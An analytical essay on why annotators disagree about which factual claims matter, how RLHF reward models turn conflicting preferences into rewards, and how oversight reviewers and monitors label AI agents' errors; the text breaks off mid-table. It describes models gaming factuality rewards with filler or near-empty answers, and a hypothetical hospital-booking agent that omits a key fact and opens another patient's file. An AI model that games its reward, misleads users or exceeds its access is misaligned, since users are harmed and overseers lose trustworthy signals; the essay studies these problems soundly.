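*Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) defines subjectivity in a way that can include labeling mistakes. The paper studied which values people see behind political and social arguments, and counted an argument as subjective if even one annotator in a group gave a different answer. It used labels from four people. If all four agreed about whether each argument appealed to personal security, for example, but each mislabeled 5% of the arguments by mistake, about 19% of arguments would still count as subjective on that value. Having the same four people relabel a sample a few weeks later would show how many of the disagreements last.

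## Which is it when annotators disagree about importance?

Researchers who build check-worthiness datasets rarely ask annotators to label the same claims twice. The evidence comes instead from annotators who discussed their disagreements, gave reasons for their labels, had different backgrounds, or answered differently worded questions.

### What survives discussion

In *WorthIt*, Daffara, Ramponi and Tonelli (2025) had two experts label 2,160 Italian social media posts about migration, climate change and public health. The annotators first decided whether a post contained a verifiable claim. If it did, they rated on a five-point scale whether a professional should check it, considering whether the claim might be false, whether it was of public interest and whether it could do harm. After each of four rounds, they met to correct mistakes, such as lapses of attention, but kept both labels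 where they interpreted a post differently.

After these discussions, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.83 for verifiability and 0.69 for check-worthiness. This suggests that importance is harder to agree on than verifiability, and it is better evidence than a comparison between datasets would be, because the same two people answered both questions. But Daffara and colleagues don't report how many labels the discussions changed, so we can't calculate how much of the original disagreement was error. The annotators also decided for themselves which disagreements were errors.

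Daffara and colleagues don't describe what the remaining disagreements were about either, but their label counts narrow it down.

| Who called the post check-worthy | Posts |
|---|---|
| Both annotators | 739 |
| Only the first | 272 |
| Only the second | 45 |
| Neither | 1,104 |

The annotators disagreed about whether 317 posts, or 15%, were check-worthy. Only the first annotator called 272 of these check-worthy, and only the second called the other 45 check-worthy. Some of these disagreements could be about verifiability, since an annotator who found no verifiable claim in a post couldn't call it check-worthy. However, the first annotator found a verifiable claim in only 72 posts where the second didn't, so verifiability can explain at most 72 of the 272. Even if it also explains all of the other 45, at least 200 disagreements are about importance.

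Many of these disagreements look like a difference in strictness. The first annotator accepted 94% of the posts that the second called check-worthy, plus many more. If the two had ranked the posts in the same order and only drawn the line in different places, they would still have disagreed on 227 posts, so strictness could account for up to 72% of the disagreements. Part of that may come from how they used the scale. The second annotator answered "neither yes nor no" 123 times and the first only 17 times, and the yes/no version counts this answer as a "no". Counting it as a "yes" would reduce the difference between their totals from 227 to 121.

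An annotator may set a stricter threshold because of their values, such as a greater tolerance for unchecked falsehoods, or because of a guess about how much time fact-checkers have. Telling both annotators to pick the 800 posts that most need checking would remove disagreement caused by such guesses and leave any difference in priorities.

### Reasons for calling a claim check-worthy

For *TrClaim-19*, Kartal and Kutlu (2020) asked annotators to give their reasons when they judged that a tweet contained a check-worthy claim. They searched Twitter for claims that two Turkish fact-checking sites had already checked, selected 2,287 tweets, and assigned three people to label each one. The nine annotators, who included Kartal and Kutlu, had degrees in subjects such as law, dentistry and history. They saw each tweet beside the professionally checked claim and said whether the tweet was relevant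 to that claim and whether it contained a check-worthy claim.

Fleiss' kappa was 0.61 for relevance and only 0.23 for check-worthiness. Vague instructions are a likelier explanation for most of this difference than carelessness, since careless annotators would probably have disagreed about relevance too. The question was just "Do you think that the tweet contains a check-worthy claim?", so each annotator had to choose a purpose and a threshold.

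Annotators gave different reasons for calling claims check-worthy. Some cited a topic, such as the economy or health. Others cited a consequence, such as people making an important life decision because of the claim. A few found a claim interesting or suspicious. Kartal and Kutlu sorted 71 differently worded reasons into 26 groups. When a tweet announced that patients would have to pay much more towards examinations and medicines, all three annotators called it check-worthy, but one cited health, another politics and the third social issues. Annotators can therefore agree on a label while having different ideas about what makes a claim important.

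The reasons annotators gave are weaker evidence that they hold different values. A reason such as "economy" describes what a claim is about but not why it matters. Kartal and Kutlu also collected no reasons for "no" labels, so when annotators disagreed, only one side gave reasons. The other side may have thought the claim trivial, obviously true or too vague to check.

Annotators often disagreed with the professionals as well. Of the 974 tweets that most annotators considered relevant to a professionally checked claim, a majority judged 345 (35%) not check-worthy, even though they knew a fact-checking site had chosen the claim. They rejected 40% of the tweets matching claims from Doğruluk Payı, which checks politicians, but only 29% of those matching claims from Teyit, which mostly covers social media.

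All three annotators rejected a tweet about the falling share of high-tech products in manufacturing and accepted one about rising youth unemployment. Kartal and Kutlu suggest that this might be because the annotators, aged 22 to 35, were closer to the second problem. That is plausible, but there were no older annotators to compare them with. The annotators could also have thought the high-tech figure unimportant because they didn't know what it implies for wages or exports.

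Allein and Moens give a more general reason to expect knowledge to matter. Fact-checkers usually skip common knowledge and look for claims that seem doubtful, so they have to guess whether a claim is true before deciding whether to check it. For example, FactCheck.org examined Donald Trump's statement that "everyone knows that walls work". Whether readers doubt it may depend on what they know about murder rates in El Paso and border walls elsewhere, and on how much they trust Trump. Allein and Moens want a definition of check-worthiness that doesn't depend on what any individual believes about the claim's truth. Annotators following the *WorthIt* guidelines are instead asked to consider whether the claim might be false, so their labels partly depend on what they know.

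### Gender, age and field of study

If differences in values cause much of the disagreement, people from different backgrounds may label claims predictably differently. Neumann, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse, but Divisive*, collected 1,592 ratings of 160 claims from 27 American crowdworkers. The workers rated whether fact-checkers should prioritise a claim, whether it would interest the public, whether it seemed true, and how likely it was to harm some demographic groups more than others. The paper analyses only the harm ratings. Such harm is one reason to prioritise a claim, but it is not the same as the claim's overall importance.

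Neumann and colleagues expected men and women to differ on abortion, immigration, Black Americans and LGBTQ issues. National survey data suggested modest gaps. In 2020, for example, 51% of women and 43% of men said they would be upset if the Supreme Court reduced abortion rights. The researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo, a long-outdated OpenAI model, rate the same claims as if it were a man or a woman, and compared the gap between its two sets of ratings with the gap between real men's and women's ratings.

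The model exaggerated the gap on nine of ten topics with one prompt and on eight with another. With the first prompt, the exaggeration was largest on health and science, where the researchers had expected little difference. It was detectable even on the statements they included to catch inattentive workers, such as "A circle is round". When the prompt didn't mention gender, the model's ratings of abortion claims were closer to the men's.

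That last result implies that the men and women in the sample did rate abortion claims differently. But if every worker supplied the same number of ratings, only about nine of the workers were women, and a few people with strong views could produce such a gap. The statistical test treated every rating as independent, although each worker supplied 59 on average. The study is therefore better evidence about the model than about men and women in general.

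Newer models had similar trouble. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) gave several leading models of the time a "backstory" describing a person and asked for that person's opinions. The results failed checks of logical consistency, stability across prompts and agreement with what stakeholders would expect. Today's models may do better, but Neumann and colleagues point out that researchers need human ratings to find out which prompts reproduce people's opinions.

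There is even less evidence on education and age. For their master's thesis, *Towards Automated Fake News Classification* (2018), Hanto and Tostrup collected labels for Norwegian political claims and analysed them by the annotators' age, education and gender. According to Konstantinovskiy and colleagues, annotators with a background in natural sciences agreed with one another about check-worthiness, while those from the humanities and medicine disagreed more among themselves. On 35 control claims, annotators in their forties scored better than those in their thirties, who scored better than those in their twenties.

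The project kept only 264 high-quality sentences, so these patterns could easily be due to chance. They also don't show that the groups had different values. Scientists might agree with each other because they read the instructions the same way, and a high score on control claims means only that someone gave the expected answers.

None of these projects compared annotators by political party, country or personal experience of the problem that a claim describes. Published fact-checks offer some indirect evidence on politics. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) found that, across topics, false statements covered by American fact-checkers were more likely than true ones to mention Democrats, with no such difference for Republicans. But this may reflect which falsehoods were circulating, and it doesn't show whether Democratic and Republican annotators would choose different claims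 from the same list.

Some of the Turkish annotators cited "national values" as a reason to check a claim. Kartal and Kutlu conclude that some claims are check-worthy only in a particular country. Foreign annotators might disagree with local ones because they have different values, or because they don't know the country well enough to see why a claim matters there.

### Does a narrower question settle the dispute?

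Annotators agree much more on some narrower questions. In the Japanese benchmark JSFactCheckBench, where annotators only had to judge a claim's role in answering a given question, all three sets of labels matched on 48 of 50 claims. At Full Fact, alpha rose from 0.53 to 0.70 when only claims about quantities counted. But naming a topic or a type of claim isn't always enough. Agreement was low in Environmental Claims and NewsClaims, two of the datasets that Majer and Šnajder compared.

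In *TrClaim-19*, the same annotators answered a narrow question, whether a tweet was relevant to a checked claim, and a broader one, whether it was worth checking. Of the 974 tweets that most annotators considered relevant, 654 (67%) still had a split vote on check-worthiness. Fleiss' kappa for check-worthiness across all 974 works out at 0.06, barely better than chance. It would be higher if the sample included more obviously trivial tweets, since all of these resembled claims that professionals had chosen to check. Still, the annotators could mostly agree on what a tweet was about without agreeing on whether anyone should check it.

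Narrowing the question can resolve a disagreement about importance, but it can also hide one. Suppose two annotators disagree about whether the claim about 1,200 cancelled operations in Leeds matters. A researcher could ask both whether it matters to voters, and then whether it matters to a patient waiting for an operation. If they agree on both answers, they may have had different readers in mind, and naming the reader in the instructions would help. But if one thinks fact-checkers should put patients first and the other would put voters first, they still disagree about priorities. Asking only about patients would produce high agreement without revealing that disagreement.

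Some projects may only need to answer the narrower question. Someone testing whether a chatbot answers questions correctly doesn't have to decide how fact-checkers should spend their time. But the resulting labels only show how important claims are for that purpose, which someone had to choose.

### Is a stable view a reasonable one?

If the two annotators give the same answers a month later, under clear instructions, their disagreement is stable. It is a case of value pluralism only if both views are also reasonable, and a consistent view can come from ignorance or partisanship. An annotator who doesn't know how many operations hospitals normally cancel may call the claim unimportant every time. A partisan annotator may always want fact-checkers to examine damaging claims about their own party but ignore similar claims about its opponents.

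Researchers could test for ignorance by telling both annotators how many operations the hospitals usually cancel and asking them to label the claim again. To test for partisanship, they could attribute the same claim to a Labour politician for half of the annotators and a Conservative one for the other half. The two politicians would need to be of similar rank, because a minister's claim can reasonably matter more than a backbencher's. If supporters of each party mainly want checks on the other side, they are not applying the same standard to both. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues explain that Full Fact's software can't use data on who is speaking to select claims, because the charity must remain impartial.

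Having a personal stake is different from being partisan. A patient on the waiting list has an interest in accurate hospital figures, but she may also understand better than most people what a false figure could cause. Similarly, Neumann and colleagues consider women's views especially relevant on abortion because misinformation often affects them most. They also mention Univision, an American broadcaster that focuses on checking claims relevant to Spanish speakers. Its priorities wouldn't suit every newsroom, but people who don't share them can see why they make sense.

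But excluding a view requires a standard too, and whoever sets it may simply exclude people who disagree with them. ClaimBuster's team dropped annotators who disagreed too often with three experts. Allein and Moens object that experts don't necessarily make more objective first guesses about whether a claim is true. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a review of datasets in a neighbouring field, found three that excluded annotators for being inconsistent with the other annotators. Such a rule could remove a well-informed annotator in the minority.

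Neumann and colleagues suggest focusing on a fair process when people have no agreed standard for which claims deserve checking. In their view, a process is unfair if it ignores or discounts a group's concerns without justification. They give the example of Snopes, which used to say it wrote about whatever the most readers were asking about. That policy treats every reader's question equally but may neglect misinformation that harms a minority.

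This is a strong argument against excluding people because of the claims they choose. It is much weaker against correcting an annotator's mistaken belief about hospital statistics, or asking her to treat both parties alike, because neither requirement favours a particular ranking of claims. The requirements still aren't perfectly neutral, because someone has to decide which facts to show, and 1,200 cancellations may look alarming beside last year's figure but routine beside the national average. Researchers can reduce the risk of biasing the labels by publishing the information they gave annotators and keeping the labels from before and after annotators saw it. A view that doesn't depend on a factual mistake or on treating the parties differently should stay in the data, even if few people share it.

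### The likely causes and the missing study

Vague instructions are the best-supported explanation for the disagreement. Annotators in *TrClaim-19* invented their own criteria, and unstated thresholds could largely explain the pattern of disagreement between the two Italian experts. Carelessness is probably a smaller cause among trained annotators. People may also waver on borderline claims, but nobody knows how often without repeat labels from the same annotators. On the four other language tasks where Abercrombie and colleagues collected repeat labels, annotators' own inconsistency could account for about three quarters of the disagreement.

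Ambiguous wording probably contributes most where annotators disagree about what a post claims. Unequal knowledge plausibly contributes too, but almost no one has tested this. Differences in values probably cause some of the disagreement, since people have different priorities and much of the Italian experts' disagreement remained after discussion. But none of these studies separates values from the other causes, so we can't measure how much of the disagreement they explain.

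To do that, researchers would need repeated labels from many annotators with known backgrounds. Existing datasets meet only some of these requirements. *When Hate Meets Facts* had five annotators, all researchers aged 26 to 45, with two to four of them on each task. *ViClaim* (2025) is much larger, with 17,116 sentences from English, German and Spanish videos, but four annotators per sentence are too few to compare groups. Neumann and colleagues recorded their workers' backgrounds, but when they found a few cases in which someone had rated the same claim more than once, they deleted these as duplicates.

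*Who and What?* (2026), which analyses the traits of annotators and texts together, suggests that few datasets have representative annotators because of the cost. A useful first study might still be affordable. If 100 people each labelled 200 claims twice, they would produce 40,000 labels. At half a minute per label and the $15 to $20 an hour that Neumann and colleagues paid, wages would be about $5,000 to $6,700. But the study could detect only large differences on individual claims. With 50 people in each of two groups and opinion fairly evenly divided, a gap would have to be about 20 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. Detecting a gap as small as the one between men and women in the abortion survey would take roughly 260 people per group. *Who and What?* recommends concentrating the annotation budget on the texts where annotators' traits seem to matter most.

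The annotators would state their politics, country and experience of the issues, answer a few questions about their values, and label the claims again a month later. Some annotators' instructions would state a purpose, while others' would only use the word "important". Before a final round of private labels, everyone would see the same background facts, and the researchers would vary the speaker's party. If people with different values still chose different claims, and kept choosing them, ignorance, vague instructions and partisanship would no longer be good explanations for the disagreement.

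## What does a reward model learn from labels that conflict?

Human labels also shape how AI models write. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score, the reward. They then train the AI model to write answers with high rewards. When the two answers contain different mistakes, the annotator has to decide which mistake matters more, but developers train the reward model only on her choice, without her reason for it.

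### From choices to rewards

The usual way to connect choices with rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r_A and r_B are the rewards of answers A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The formula's prediction depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, it predicts that half of annotators will choose A. A gap of 1 in A's favour raises that to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers fit the rewards by minimising the average of −log(p) over all the choices in the data, where p is the probability the formula gave to the answer the annotator chose.

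In the museum example, let answer A have the right opening day but the wrong architect, and answer B the right architect but the wrong opening day. Suppose 60 out of 100 annotators think like the visitor and choose A, while the other 40 think like the student and choose B. If p is the predicted probability of choosing A, the average loss is −0.6 log(p) − 0.4 log(1 − p). This is lowest when p = 0.6, which gives

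r_A − r_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln(1.5) = 0.405

So far, the reward model represents the split accurately. The next stage of training exaggerates it. Developers train the AI model to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives a relation between an answer's reward and how much more likely training makes it. For two answers, it implies

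odds of A after training = odds of A before training × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model writes A and B equally often and β is 0.1, the odds after training are exp(4.05), or about 58 to 1. The trained model writes A about 98% of the time.

With β at 1, the same reward gap would produce A 60% of the time, matching the annotators, but only because the starting model was equally likely to write A or B. If it had written B 90% of the time, training with β at 1 would produce A only 14% of the time, and β at 0.1 would produce A 87% of the time.

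*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme version of this "preference collapse" and shows that it can happen even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. With no penalty, a 51% majority is enough to make the trained model choose the majority's answer every time.

Their remedy is a different penalty that encourages variety and makes the trained model write answers in the proportions the rewards imply. On two small models, this penalty reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%.

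Matching the proportions doesn't necessarily serve users better, though. Suppose 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B, like the annotators, and the model can't tell who is asking. If it always writes A, 60% of users get the answer they prefer. If it randomly writes A 60% of the time and B the rest, only 52% do (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), because the visitors, who prefer A, lose more than the students gain.

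### Three crowds with the same reward gap

Very different groups of annotators can produce a 60/40 split.

| Annotators | Share choosing A | Same choice if asked again |
|---|---|---|
| 60% care more about the opening day, 40% about the architect | 60% | 100% |
| Everyone prefers A, but each person picks the wrong answer 40% of the time | 60% | 52% |
| 20% prefer A, and the other 80% have no preference and guess | 60% | 60% |

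All three groups give a reward gap of 0.405, which with β at 0.1 leads to a model that writes A 98% of the time. This is good for the second group, where everyone wanted A, and nobody in the third group minds. But in the first group, 40% of people nearly always get the answer with the mistake that matters more to them.

The last column shows that repeated labels would distinguish the groups. Standard reward models train only on the choices, so they cannot separate disagreement about importance from careless work.

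Many developers make the problem worse by taking a majority vote before training. If the only label left is "A is better", the loss for this pair keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards grows, however large it gets, so training keeps pushing them apart. A small panel's vote could also go to B by chance.

### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't part of the reward model's input. In the museum example, the annotator's plans for Monday are hidden context. Hidden context also includes vague instructions that two annotators read differently, and even random lapses.

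The paper's main example is also about which information matters. A company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to American colleges, and asks its users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This helps the majority slightly and hurts poorer students a lot.

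Choices between two answers don't show how much the difference matters to each person. Suppose the information is worth −1 point to each of 80 richer students, because it annoys them, and 50 points to each of 20 poorer ones. The average benefit is 9.2 points per student. If it were worth only one point to each of the poorer students, the average would be −0.6. In both cases, the students would vote 80 to 20 against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

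A reward model instead learns a ranking by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by how often it beats the others on average. This can produce odd results. For example, a third museum answer, C, might be B with one more minor mistake. Visitors rank the answers A, B, C, and students rank them B, C, A. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the results are as follows.

| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
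|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Adding C, a worse copy of B, reverses the order of A and B. B now gets the highest reward, about 0.3 above A's, although 60% of annotators still prefer A to B. The visitors could restore the original order by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

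They also prove that the rewards do rank answers by average benefit if the hidden context acts like random noise of the same kind for every answer. Ordinary mistakes by annotators may come close to meeting this condition, but disagreements about which claims matter don't, because they raise the value of some answers and lower the value of others.

### Disagreement in real preference data

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how common such conflicts are in two datasets used to train reward models. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of answers with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

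The researchers then classified a sample of these disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause per pair.

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from personal preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The importance of claims isn't one of their categories of disagreement, but it probably contributes to several. People who disagree about how much detail to include may also disagree about which facts are worth including. The "errors" category covers errors in a response that one annotator missed and errors that both noticed but judged differently.

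The evidence for personal preferences is indirect, because the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from reading the answers and no annotator labelled the same pair twice. Annotators may disagree about two answers because their lengths differ, but the same annotator might also choose differently the next day.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many annotators have no settled preference to report. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI answers, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Annotators who rated two nearly identical exchanges gave them scores at least 15 points apart in 20% of 683 such pairs.

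They looked more closely at 44 cases in which the exchanges were identical but the ratings still differed by this much. They classified 57% as "non-attitudes", where the text gave people no real basis for a preference, and 32% as "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Neither dataset in the study is about the importance of factual claims, but an annotator with no interest in visiting the museum or in its architecture may be in a similar position when she has to choose between A and B.

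In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests to an AI model were. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests, because the more consistent annotators rated harm about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency doesn't average out as symmetrical noise would.

However, someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering for consistency could therefore favour people with strict views, and some verdicts may have reversed because the filter changed whose values count. The study doesn't test whether the filtered labels produce a better reward model.

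In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) question whether annotators should have to choose one answer. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI answers to questions about life in Malaysia. Three people saw each question and marked each of three answers as acceptable or not. For 85 of the 107 questions (79%), at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority. A reward model trained to pick one winner would discard the other acceptable answers.

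One example is the question of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, then joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. People in different parts of the country may reasonably disagree about which year is the important one.

The 79% is weaker evidence of distinct points of view than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of questions would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The result mainly shows that people often find several answers good enough. When they do, always giving the same answer does less harm than the museum example suggests.

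### Rewards for factual accuracy

Some developers reward factual accuracy directly instead of asking annotators for an overall preference. The reward is the share of a response's claims that are supported, calculated much as in FActScore. This removes much of the human disagreement from training, but it also rewards the model for leaving out claims that might be unsupported.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that a model rewarded only for the share of its claims that were correct wrote much shorter and less detailed answers. An answer with one correct fact is easier to produce than an answer with 50, and both can earn a perfect score. When they also rewarded detail, an early version of their model added correct facts that were less relevant to the question. Asked who Leon Wildes was, it said he was an immigration attorney and then listed many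 correct facts about immigration law.

Their final reward adds three parts:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats the starting model's, otherwise 0)

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. A language model decides whether the new answer is better than the starting model's. The researchers set the weights λ and μ by hand. The share of supported claims rose by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six tests, and answers contained 23% more supported claims.

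The first part of the formula gives safe claims an advantage. Suppose a model can make nine claims about the museum that are certainly true. The reward for these is 9/10, or 0.90. Adding the opening day changes the reward to 10/11 (0.91) if the day is right and 9/11 (0.82) if it is wrong, so it raises the expected reward only if the model has more than a 90% chance of being right. The threshold is the same for the colour of the front door. If the model has an 80% chance of being right about the opening day and is certain to be right about the door, mentioning the door raises the expected reward and mentioning the opening day lowers it.

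Rewarding detail lowers the threshold, but equally for every claim. Only the third part of the formula can reflect what the user wanted to know, and it depends on a language model's overall assessment of the answer.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained the same small model with five published methods, including this one. On a common set of tests, none substantially improved on the model without retraining. One method, whose reward was built for short questions, had the highest share of supported claims, but it reduced biographies to an average of 0.6 claims, which made them almost useless.

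Amatya and colleagues also looked for "filler", meaning claims that are true but irrelevant to the question. The reward from Chen and colleagues' method rose with the amount of filler, and 36% of the biographies from the model trained with it contained some. But the rate was between 36% and 46% for all the models that wrote long answers, so this doesn't show that the reward made the problem worse. Amatya and colleagues also trained this model for only a tenth as many steps as Chen and colleagues did, which may have been too few for it to learn to exploit the reward.

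Removing irrelevant claims lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 15 percentage points for models that answered at length. A language model decided which claims were irrelevant, but when two of the researchers checked a sample, their consensus labels matched only 55% of its decisions to remove a claim. A stricter reward for relevance would bring such disputed judgements into training.

Other researchers have tried simpler corrections. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) tests each sentence against the question alone and removes those that are trivially true. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the number of claims in an answer with the number in the original model's answer, to discourage short, evasive answers. This involved a trade-off between detail and accuracy, and the paper leaves the balance to be chosen for each application.

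### Moving the dispute into the weights

A rubric, or list of things that a good answer should contain, deals with omissions more directly. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a checklist of facts for each question before training begins. If each fact is weighted by importance, the model gets a higher reward for including the opening day than the colour of the door. OpenAI's HealthBench gives its criteria different numbers of points, and the VITAL scores showed that weights help detect a wrong key fact.

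But someone has to set the weights. Under the visitor's weights, answer A scores 0.93 and answer B scores 0.64. If these scores were the rewards, a model that started out equally likely to write either answer would, after training with β at 0.1, write A about 95% of the time, compared with about 5% under the student's weights. The annotators' disagreement would no longer appear in the preference data, because whoever wrote the rubric would have settled it in advance.

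Rubrics make the decision easier to inspect, since anyone can read the weights and object to them. They can also show that there is no need to choose between two sets of weights, because an answer with the right opening day and the right architect gets the top score under both. The dispute matters when the model can't get both facts right or has room for only one.

### When relabelling changes few preferences

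Disagreement about individual labels doesn't always affect the preferences a reward model trains on. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) built a dataset from 100 questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. Four language models answered each question using retrieved legal passages, which contained the necessary information in half the cases. Another model then labelled the answers.

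A fixed rule turned the labels into preferences. It ranked declining to answer above trying when the passages didn't contain the answer, and below trying when they did. When both models tried, the rule compared their answers on faithfulness (whether the passages supported them), then correctness, then completeness. This produced 1,220 pairs with a clear preference.

Three more language models relabelled everything. Raw agreement on faithfulness across the four judges was 84%, but kappa was only 0.38, partly because 86% of answers were labelled "fully supported". Yet the new labels preserved the direction of 91.7% of the preferences and reversed only 1.2%.

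Most of this stability comes from the 957 of 1,220 pairs in which one model answered and the other declined. Telling which model had answered is an easier task, and the judges almost never disagreed about it.

| What decided the preference | Pairs | Direction preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model answered or declined | 957 | 99.8% |
| Faithfulness, correctness or completeness | 263 | About 62% |

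Relabelling the 263 harder pairs reversed at most 15 preferences (6%) and presumably turned another third or so into ties. Replacing a preference with a tie is less harmful for training than adding a contradictory label would be.

The rule also ranked faithfulness above correctness in advance, and the instructions treated an unsupported main conclusion as worse than an unsupported secondary claim. People asked for their own preferences might disagree about both rankings. All four judges were language models, which may share assumptions that lawyers would not, and no legal experts checked their labels.

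A reward model trained on consistent preferences can still learn to reward the wrong thing, such as length instead of good use of evidence. When the passages contained the answer, preferred answers averaged 94 tokens (short pieces of text), while the rejected refusals averaged 11. Training on the original legal pairs raised one model's accuracy only from 59% to 62%. After the researchers rewrote answers to make their lengths more similar, accuracy reached 82%, although the test included pairs rewritten in the same way.

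### What would it take to preserve both views?

An easy first step is to ask annotators how much better their preferred answer is. Suppose the 60 visitors call A "slightly better", while the 40 students call B "significantly better". Afsharrad and colleagues describe a method from HelpSteer2 that multiplies the loss by up to 3 for strong preferences. With a multiplier of 3, the students' choices would count as 120 against the visitors' 60, and B would get the higher reward. With a multiplier of 1.5, the two answers would tie. Afsharrad and colleagues propose learning the boundaries between the levels from data instead of using arbitrary multipliers. But people may still use "significantly" differently, and some may exaggerate to get more influence.

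Distributional reward models estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested two versions on data that mixed choices based on helpfulness with choices based on harmlessness, without marking which was which. On prompts designed to trick an AI model into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. One distributional version did so 13% of the time when the researchers used a score near the bottom of each answer's range, and its accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

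This approach can work with one label per pair and no information about annotators. It favours answers that nobody strongly dislikes, such as a museum answer with both facts right, but an answer that mentions neither fact might also do well. A wide range of scores doesn't show why people disagree, because careless labels can widen the range as much as different values can.

Zhang and colleagues trained a distributional model on every annotator's label. They tested how well reward models could pick out pairs on which people strongly disagreed, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On MultiPref, the distributional model scored 0.615, compared with 0.458 for a standard model trained on majority votes and 0.438 for one trained on all the labels. At 0.615, it would still rank a disputed pair above an undisputed one only about six times in ten. It predicted individual preferences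 about as accurately as the standard models.

Collecting several labels per pair is expensive. If a comparison takes two minutes and annotators earn $20 an hour, 10,000 pairs cost about $6,700 with one label each and $26,700 with four. But developers who already collect several labels can publish them at little extra cost. Xu and colleagues note that HelpSteer2 originally contained only average scores and later included the individual ones.

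Developers could also train a separate reward model for each group, such as visitors and students. They would need to record each annotator's group, collect enough labels from every group, and find out which group a user belongs to. Small groups raise the cost. To get 10,000 labels from a group that makes up 5% of annotators, a developer without targeted recruitment would have to collect 200,000 labels, which would cost about $133,000 at the same rates. Xu and colleagues recommend recruiting by quota, as survey researchers do, but they report that the developers of major models have disclosed almost nothing about their annotators since 2022.

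If the model can't tell which group a user belongs to, developers still have to combine the rewards. Xu and colleagues mention MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-served group. If A and B were the only answers and both groups had equal stakes, it would aim for an even mix whether visitors made up 60% or 95% of users. That protects minorities but gives a very small group as much influence as a large one. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier work on rewards for diverse users mostly relied on simulated disagreement, so its results may not apply to real people.

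Grouping people by age or nationality would not help much with the museum question, because the same person could be a visitor one week and a student the next. User-set weights fit this case better. A developer could generate several answers, check their claims and choose the answer that scores highest under the user's weights. This requires claim-level labels or automatic checks instead of overall preferences, and it takes computing time for every answer. Chen and colleagues cut the time to check one answer from about two minutes to under five seconds, but only by running many parts of the process in parallel.

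Users would also have to know which facts matter. Someone asking about a medicine may not realise that its interaction with another drug is the most important fact, so a developer would need to set minimum weights for safety information. Few people would want to fill in a form before asking about a museum. A question from the model about whether they are planning a visit could replace the form.

Training may discourage clarifying questions. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model grade responses to ambiguous requests, those that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. A model trained on these grades would learn to guess what the user needs, even when it could find out with one short question.

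## What happens when overseers disagree about which errors matter?

Developers keep judging a model's output after training. Reviewers read samples of it, and programs called monitors flag suspect records for them. An oversight label is a human judgement, such as "this error is serious", used to check, correct or monitor an AI system.

Suppose an AI agent that books hospital appointments tells a patient the wrong floor for the clinic, doesn't mention that her new appointment cancels the old one, and briefly opens another patient's file. Two reviewers could agree on all of this and still label it differently, because each label combines a fact with a judgement of importance. The wrong floor is a serious flaw if a few lost minutes matter enough. The omission is misleading if she would have chosen differently had she known. Whether the file access deserves a report depends on how much weight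 to give a privacy breach that did no visible damage.

### One monitor, two detection rates

Suppose reviewers A and B read 1,000 records of the agent's work and mark the ones that contain a serious error.

| | B marks it | B leaves it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
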